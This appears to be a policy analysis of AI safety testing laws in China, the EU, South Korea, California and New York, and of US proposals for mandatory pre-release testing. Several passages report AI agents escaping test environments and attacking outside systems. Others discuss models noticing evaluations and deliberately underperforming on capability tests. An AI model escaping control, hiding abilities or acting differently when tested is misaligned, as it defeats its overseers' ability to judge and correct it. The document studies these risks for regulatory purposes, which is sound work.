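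English accounts differ on who carries out the assessment. The Library of Congress says providers apply for one to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In the translation published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, providers conduct it themselves. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, suggests that providers do much of the work, using methods that regulators and outside testers can also apply. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support filing, so a provider that ignored it would presumably struggle to file.

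The standard sets out the tests in unusual detail:

1. The provider samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
2. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and updates the bank every month.
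3. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and has people judge the answers, then does the same with automated checks. Both times, at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks.
4. It tests refusals with two further banks of at least 500 questions each. From a sample of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%. From a similar sample that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

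Some of the questions that a model should answer are about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss anything political. Its developer has to teach it acceptable answers. The provider must also repeat its safety assessment after an important update.

The tests mostly cover content. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Most of the others are commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, or violations of personal rights, such as privacy. None of the 31 deals specifically with helping someone build a weapon, attacking computer networks or escaping human control, so a model capable of hacking into a bank could pass every test. "Endangering national security" is on the list, but as a type of content to keep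 out of answers.

The pass rate also shows that the tests are meant to catch offensive or inaccurate answers, which usually do limited harm even if they make up one answer in ten. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for a model that could explain how to make a pathogen more infectious.

Providers file through local cyberspace authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced 48 newly filed services in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued recorded information on generative artificial intelligence services* lists another 72 in May and 120 in July. The figures count only services that completed the procedure, so they don't show how many failed or gave up.

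The Cyberspace Administration can take an unfiled service offline, which Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) considers more likely if the service has many users or produces illegal content. App stores must check that a service complies before listing it. AI companions that imitate people also need a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system licensing, which is fair given how many ways there are to keep a service from the public.

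#### Moves towards severe risks in 2026

Chinese officials paid more attention to severe risks in 2026, though mostly outside the filing procedure. In February the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, calls this the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul yet. But the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks, and the academy has usually published results without naming the models.

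In May China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could become the first Chinese rule to make safety from runaway agents compulsory, depending on what developers must test under the final text.

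TC260, the body that drafts China's AI safety standards, set up a dedicated working group in March. In September it published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that people may become unable to foresee or control its direction. The same month Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

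These warnings have not yet led to tests that a model must pass. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but it added no new legal requirements, as *AI Safety in China* pointed out. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, said Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang thinks the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

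Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai in July, likewise found that regulators focused mainly on information security and content. Leading Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that they treated safety as a matter of compliance. If so, developers may not test for risks that the regulator's tests leave out. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in the same month that the authorities were building another benchmark. The concerns behind it included data leaks and invented answers, which are closer to the old priorities.

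Open models are a particular gap, because Chinese developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. AI Safety in China describes a paper by two legal scholars at Tongji University, who found that China lacked adequate ways to assess the risks of such models and proposed a permanent centre to do it. For now developers use their own judgement. In August Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at exploiting security flaws, and said it had decided to delay publishing the weights for two weeks of tests and safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The same month another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got out of a test environment at UK AISI, an ability that a bank of questions about content would not have revealed.

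In October China's commerce ministry proposed export licences for some advanced AI technology, citing attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. The technology covered would include models that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on data important to national security or public safety. Exporters already have to register such transfers while the ministry considers the final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These controls apply to exports, so they would not require developers to test models before launching them in China.

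### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to test for the severe risks that China's filing procedure mostly leaves out. It sets rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is just over the threshold.

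Officials can apply this threshold before anyone has tested the model, but it is a crude measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. The European Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model while it is still in training.

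#### What the developer has to do

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, 2026). The tests must include attempts to make the model misbehave.

A code of practice fills in much of the detail. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

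The code names four risks that signatories must always examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, tests the model and decides whether the model meets them. It must then give the Commission's AI Office a model report with the results and its reasons for going ahead, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The code also calls for tests by independent outsiders, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough.

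The developer does not need government approval to release a model. The AI Office receives the report, but the developer can put the model on sale the same day, without waiting for officials to read the report or agree with it.

#### What the AI Office can do

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to investigate developers, require technical evaluations, restrict a model's sale in the EU and impose fines, as *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* describes. It can run an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand that they get access to the model, including its source code.

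The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that refusing a request for information can lead to a fine, and that the rules apply wherever a developer has its headquarters.

But the law applies only when a company offers its model in the EU. In May 2026, before the enforcement powers took effect, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The new powers would help little with a model offered only to American partners, as Mythos 5.1 was.

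#### Who supervises what

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on them. If a Spanish firm builds software for ranking job applicants on an American model, a Spanish authority checks the software and the AI Office supervises the model. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about a model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. If the same company develops both the model and the product, the AI Office can supervise both.

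This division is reasonable because 27 countries would struggle to find enough specialists to test the same few models. It also gives developers one European office to deal with. But a national authority that notices a dangerous fault in a product may depend on that office to get the underlying model changed.

#### The planned investigations

By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations that summer. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies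 on 24 November.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026, but could delay them until January. Punto Informatico had already described the October requests as an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

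The main legal question is when the Act starts to apply. It exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and the models in these incidents were still being tested. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

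The companies can reply that a model they never offered to customers was never on the market. If they win, the EU will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer decides to sell it. If the Commission wins, its powers would extend to tests inside companies, where several of the worst incidents of 2026 began, but no government body would be required to test a model before release.

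### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a legislative first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). South Korea was the first individual country to bring such duties into force, but the EU's were already in force, although nobody could yet enforce them.

The act has separate rules for three kinds of AI, as IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains. Generative AI must meet transparency requirements. "High-impact" AI, in fields like healthcare and recruitment, needs safeguards such as human oversight. The safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, which the government defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

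South Korea's law requires developers of high-performance systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the science ministry on what they have done. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists a risk management plan and measures to protect users among the requirements. The ministry's compliance guidelines include red-teaming as a good practice, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The law does not make release conditional on a particular test or on the ministry's agreement.

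Critics think the government has kept the law's reach as small as it could. The law's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and a model trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about a trillion parameters to reach it. The government also chose not to add to the act's list of high-risk uses. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* regards this as a sign that the government is reluctant to expand oversight.

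Enforcement is also light. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reports that the government also planned a guidance period before imposing any fines. The revised decree it approved in July 2026 deals with matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

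### California and New York

American states have gone further than Congress, but mostly by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Like the Korean rules, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, or evade their developers' control. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent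 to which outside evaluators were involved.

SB 53 requires some testing indirectly. The law makes a company follow its own framework, so it must carry out any test it promises there. But the company writes the framework, and a vague one is easier to follow than a demanding one. Companies must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but neither office can block a release. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

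New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will be similar. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties that weren't specific enough, so she agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original threshold combined 10²⁶ operations with more than $100 million in computing costs. The final version adopts California's definitions instead.

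The changes also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. From January 2027, large developers must publish risk management documents, follow them and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026).

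New York has given the work to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, so the state's requirements could become stricter than California's. A financial regulator knows how to examine large companies' risk controls, but it would have to hire people who can judge tests for biological weapons risk.

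Both state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not repeal any state law by itself, because that would take Congress or the courts.

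### Who requires government testing?

| Law | Models covered | Who tests | What the developer must show | Timing | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: interim measures and national standard | Public services that can influence opinion | Provider; regulator oversees filing | Mainly that answers meet content rules | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration |
| EU: AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code; AI Office if it chooses | That it has assessed and reduced severe risks | Before release and afterwards; no approval needed | AI Office, by restricting sale in the EU |
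| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Developer | That it manages risks and incidents | Throughout the system's life; no approval needed | Science ministry can order a company to correct a breach |
| California: SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developer, under its own framework | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Publication at release | Nobody under this law |
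| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Developer, under its own framework | Published risk documents and incident reports | Mainly disclosure | No approval needed before release |

None of the five laws requires a government body to test a model for severe risks before its release. China can keep a service from the public until it completes the filing procedure, but a dangerous model could complete it if its answers were acceptable. The EU requires developers to test for severe risks themselves. Its AI Office could also evaluate a model, but it has no duty to do so before release.

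Two plans could change this. China's mandatory standard for agents may cover some severe risks, and Australia's planned duties include independent evaluation of frontier models.

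## Should testing before release be mandatory?

Several bills in the US Congress would regulate frontier developers more tightly than California or New York does. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to comply, both say testing should be mandatory, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a release if a test goes badly.

A government can require testing without having the power to block a release, or the reverse. OpenAI wants mandatory testing without a government veto over releases. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models through export controls, although no federal law had required the company to submit them for testing.

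### Who wants what

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff and computing power. CAISI would recommend fixes but could not stop a launch. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has since called for shared safety standards that determine when development should slow or stop. Such standards are hard to reconcile with leaving every release decision to the developer, but OpenAI still presents the June paper as its plan for a federal law.

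Anthropic wants testing to be mandatory and wants the government to be able to block a model's deployment. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's proposed framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer also had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wanted officials to use the blocking power only against four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. He also asked for safeguards against political favouritism, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*.

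The bill that Anthropic then drafted and circulated in Congress would make blocking a model difficult. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk exceeding California's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. Outside evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent risks to Commerce within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that these evaluators could certify themselves and that the judge would not have to defer to them or to Commerce.

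The main rival proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the act would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use without going to court first. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

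Despite these powers, the FRONTIER Act would not require an outside test before each release. The bill would require verifiers to report at least every six months (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so a company could launch a model between reports. The company would have to publish its own risk assessments by launch. If a verifier concluded that the new model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell the government.

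The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to mandatory government testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access before release. The NSA would then have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, unless the government missed its deadline.

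Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed requiring developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. They have also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to set standards and both government and outside groups to test models continuously. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide said that weapons tests might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be well suited to testing whether agents deceive their operators.

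The Trump administration prefers voluntary testing and what Trump calls self-policing. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, criticised even Anthropic's draft. According to a Russian-language iXBT report, he said that a lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. In Britain, Kanishka Narayan has said only that he would consider a law if one became necessary.

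Civil liberties groups have focused on secrecy. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation led a group letter asking the White House to publish how it reviews models, and IAPP reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the document describing the process. Some advocates of open models distrust strict control more generally. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

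Democrats will control both chambers from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a law should contain. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the old Congress ends. Trump could also veto a new bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

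### What compulsion would fix

When testing is voluntary, a careful developer may wait for results while a rival skips the test, as Anthropic did with UK AISI's test of Mythos 5.1. A legal requirement would remove the advantage of skipping, at least among companies selling in the same market. This argument supports an American law more strongly than a British one, because the US government can bind the leading developers at home and has already asked them to withhold models from testers abroad.

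Mandatory testing could also stop companies from judging their own models. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model has an incentive to interpret ambiguous results favourably. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about unreleased models escaping control. They asked for mandatory evaluations by independent testers and for safety standards written by government.

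A mandatory test can still be lax if the developer chooses the tester. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least troublesome checks. The FRONTIER Act would address some of this problem by licensing verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, says licensing would let the government remove a verifier whose work failed in practice. But developers would still choose among the licensed firms. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over disasters they failed to foresee, so the threat of losing a licence would have to be credible to keep their checks rigorous.

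The strongest argument for mandatory testing is that a dangerous model can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. If criminals use one to shut down a hospital, for example, they harm patients who have no contract with the model's developer. The developer keeps the revenue from an early release but may pay for only part of the damage. Lawsuits can correct this for ordinary faults, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say developers should remain liable. However, a court cannot make a company pay more than it has, and compensation cannot reverse a harm such as a pandemic.

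Opponents can reply that such disasters remain hypothetical. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. That supports limiting compulsory tests to severe risks, but it is a poor reason to require none, since the tests are meant to find dangers before they harm anyone.

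### What it could cost

The extended review in the American AI Security Act would take 60 days. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the best models' cyber capabilities would improve by about a third in that time. Waiting would be expensive for a company, and it could hurt defenders who need the new model to find weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI's plan would reduce this problem by letting trusted partners use a model during CAISI's review.

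OpenAI and Gottheimer would both let a company release a model if the government did not finish testing it by a deadline. This protects developers from slow officials, but with CAISI's present budget, several large releases in the same month could overwhelm its staff, and some models would then go out untested. Any mandatory scheme therefore needs funding for testers before it takes effect, as OpenAI recommends.

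A second objection is that large firms can afford compliance and small ones cannot. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The objection is fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act's verification duty, which applies only to developers with gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. It would be stronger against a law covering every model above a low computing threshold. Exempting small firms is also risky, because one of them might find a cheap way to train a dangerous model. The Act partly addresses this risk by requiring any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a risk report and disclose serious incidents.

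Political misuse is a more serious objection, because a president who disliked a company could punish it by blocking its models. Five Democratic senators complained in August that the Trump administration's treatment of frontier models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the risk of such misuse might lead even someone who takes safety seriously to limit emergency powers.

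Secrecy makes misuse harder to detect. Thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, preferred mostly unclassified testing by CAISI because a classified process could become licensing in practice. Gottheimer's bill would assign testing to the NSA, so it would need particularly strong rules on what the agency must publish.

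But officials restricted models in June without any testing law, so leaving the law unchanged does not protect companies from such restrictions. The FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to give written reasons for an order restricting a model and say what the developer must do to get it lifted. Congress would receive a copy of the order, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Developers had none of these protections in June. Under the bill, such an order would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though a hostile administration might find other grounds.

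Open models from abroad limit what any national law can do. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly worked with them, but anyone else who had already downloaded the model could probably keep using it. Gottheimer has separately proposed banning Chinese open models from US government devices. That might protect agencies from hidden flaws, but it would not stop a criminal from using one of the models to attack a bank.

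Testing domestic models can still be useful. If an American model can do something that no open model can, delaying its release by even a few months gives banks and hospitals time to repair their systems. The delay helps much less once an equally capable open model is available.

### What a test can establish

Testers' methods were still unreliable in 2026, which matters more for a law that blocks releases than for one that only gathers information. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to identify which records of conversations and tasks came from tests. The leading models did clearly better than chance, though worse than people. This gives testers a reason to doubt good behaviour in an artificial scenario, although it does not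 show that a model will change its behaviour when it detects a test.

A model may also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on capability tests, which is another reason to trust a high score more than a low one. Testers can make scenarios more realistic and examine the model's internal workings, but both require time and access.

Testers often have little time, and their results quickly become outdated, as UK AISI's first findings on Mythos did. In 30 days, testers can find many faults that a developer missed, but they can't rule out a technique that users will discover over the next year. Models therefore need repeated testing after release, even when the first result is good.

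Officials also have no agreed standard for passing a model. The test in the FRONTIER Act would be whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree completely about how much medical research justifies a small chance of a pandemic. The bill would give a Commerce official 180 days to write rules for developers' safety plans and for licensing verifiers, which might narrow the disagreement. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft for never letting Commerce define what counts as a safe model.

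In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR examined Anthropic's claim that in July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

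This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence indicated. METR's review supports giving outsiders a legal right to see unpublished evidence more strongly than it supports a rule that treats a favourable review as proof of safety.

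### When a release test comes too late

Several of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models, including the OpenAI models that broke into Australia's Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face. A mandatory test shortly before launch would not have prevented either incident.

The proposals differ in how well they cover this period. OpenAI's June paper would require companies to report serious incidents involving "deployed models", which seems to leave out the model in the Medicare case, but it also proposes periodic outside assessments of powerful models in internal use. Gottheimer's review applies before release or after a substantial modification, so it too would probably miss a model that a company has only begun to test.

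The FRONTIER Act covers internal use more fully. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new model may spend only weeks in internal testing, so three months is a long gap. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and asks for examination before companies deploy models internally.

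Anthropic's draft bill would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model, and would require the company to report a model that escaped and got into outside systems. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, cited both provisions in a reply to critics that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. thezvi argues that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would trigger nothing because it caused too little damage. That seems wrong about reporting, given what Cimino describes. It is more plausible that a court would not act, since a judge would have to be convinced that a small incident pointed to an imminent catastrophe.

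More testing could cause incidents, as one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations did in July. According to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop further testing of advanced models until safeguards are adequate. A law that requires tests should therefore also require secure places to run them and staff who can stop an agent while it is working.

### A hypothetical: 100 models and one imperfect test

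Suppose 100 models are ready for release and 5 of them are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

The test catches 4 of the 5 dangerous models (80%). It also flags 9.5 of the 95 safe models on average, so only about 30% of the 13.5 flagged models are dangerous. Among the 86.5 that pass, about 1.2% are dangerous, compared with 5% before the test.

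Whether to block the flagged models depends on how the cost of delay compares with the harm prevented. In a hypothetical case, each blocked model costs society $100 million in delay, and each dangerous model does $1 billion of harm on average if released, which could represent a 10% chance of a $10 billion disaster. If developers fix every dangerous model the government blocks, blocking prevents $4 billion of harm and costs $1.35 billion, so it is clearly worthwhile. With the same delay costs, blocking breaks even when a dangerous model would do about $338 million of harm on average.

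Other assumptions change the verdict:

| Assumptions | Harm prevented | Cost of blocking | Cost of waiting for tests | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn harm per dangerous model; tests cause no extra wait | $4bn | $1.35bn | None | $2.65bn gain |
| Harm falls to $200m | $0.8bn | $1.35bn | None | $0.55bn loss |
| $1bn harm; every model waits for its test, at $30m each | $4bn | $1.35bn | $3bn | $0.35bn loss |
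| $1bn harm; only 1 model in 100 is dangerous | $0.8bn | $1.07bn | None | $0.27bn loss |
| Harm rises to $10bn; every model waits | $40bn | $1.35bn | $3bn | $35.65bn gain |

People who disagree about compulsory testing may have different rows of this table in mind. Someone who expects modest harm will see testing as mostly wasted delay, while someone who fears a pandemic will accept many false alarms to prevent one. In the third row, making all 100 models wait does more harm than blocking the 13.5 that fail, so government testers should start early and work alongside the developer.

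The example overstates the benefit of testing because it ignores the possibility that dangerous models could learn to hide their abilities. If they did, and the test caught only 40% of them, testing would prevent $2 billion of harm in the first row instead of $4 billion. Officials would also be wrong to assume that the models that passed were safe.

### Between a notice and a licence

A law could give officials much more than notice of a new model without requiring them to approve every release. The main designs differ in who can stop a model and how quickly.

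| Design | Who can stop a release? | Nearest example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer | Registration under the FRONTIER Act | Officials may know little beyond the company's own account |
| Compulsory test, no veto | The developer | OpenAI's June paper | A company can publish a bad result and launch anyway |
| Court order | A judge, at Commerce's request | Anthropic's draft | May be too slow or demand too much proof |
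| Emergency order | The commerce secretary, with later review | FRONTIER Act | A president could misuse it |
| Time-limited approval | The NSA, for up to 60 days | American AI Security Act | Late reviews let models through |
| Full licensing | The licensing authority | Approval of new medicines | Needs a pass mark that nobody has agreed |
| Check before internal use | Depends on the law | Americans for Responsible Innovation's letter | Hard to say when internal use begins |

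Notification takes little effort and keeps officials from being surprised. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without registering each year. The penalty for breaking this rule would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that spends at least $1 billion on AI development.

A compulsory test without a veto would add independent evidence and put public pressure on the developer. In the example of the 100 models, if companies voluntarily fixed three of the four dangerous models that the test caught, the public would get most of the benefit and officials would not gain a power they could abuse. However, the fourth company might be the most reckless, and bad publicity might not stop it.

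Cimino defends the court order as a safeguard against abuse and says a judge could act quickly in an emergency. thezvi prefers to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible. A judge's decision is like a second test, which should prevent some false alarms but will also let through some dangerous models that the first test caught. Anthropic's draft makes it more likely that dangerous models will get through. According to Hashim, the judge would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

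The FRONTIER Act's emergency order suits a fast-moving danger better, since it takes effect at once and a court can review it later. It can also be narrower than a ban, because the secretary could restrict a model to particular users or require certain safeguards, such as keeping its agents off the internet while offline research continued. But the secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing the order. Fathom wants officials to have milder powers that they could use earlier to make companies close gaps.

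Full licensing would offer the most control if tests were reliable, but at present officials would have to approve models without an agreed standard. They would face much more criticism for approving one model that caused a disaster than for delaying ten safe ones, so they would probably become too cautious. Time-limited approval reduces the risk of excessive caution, provided the agency has enough staff to finish its work.

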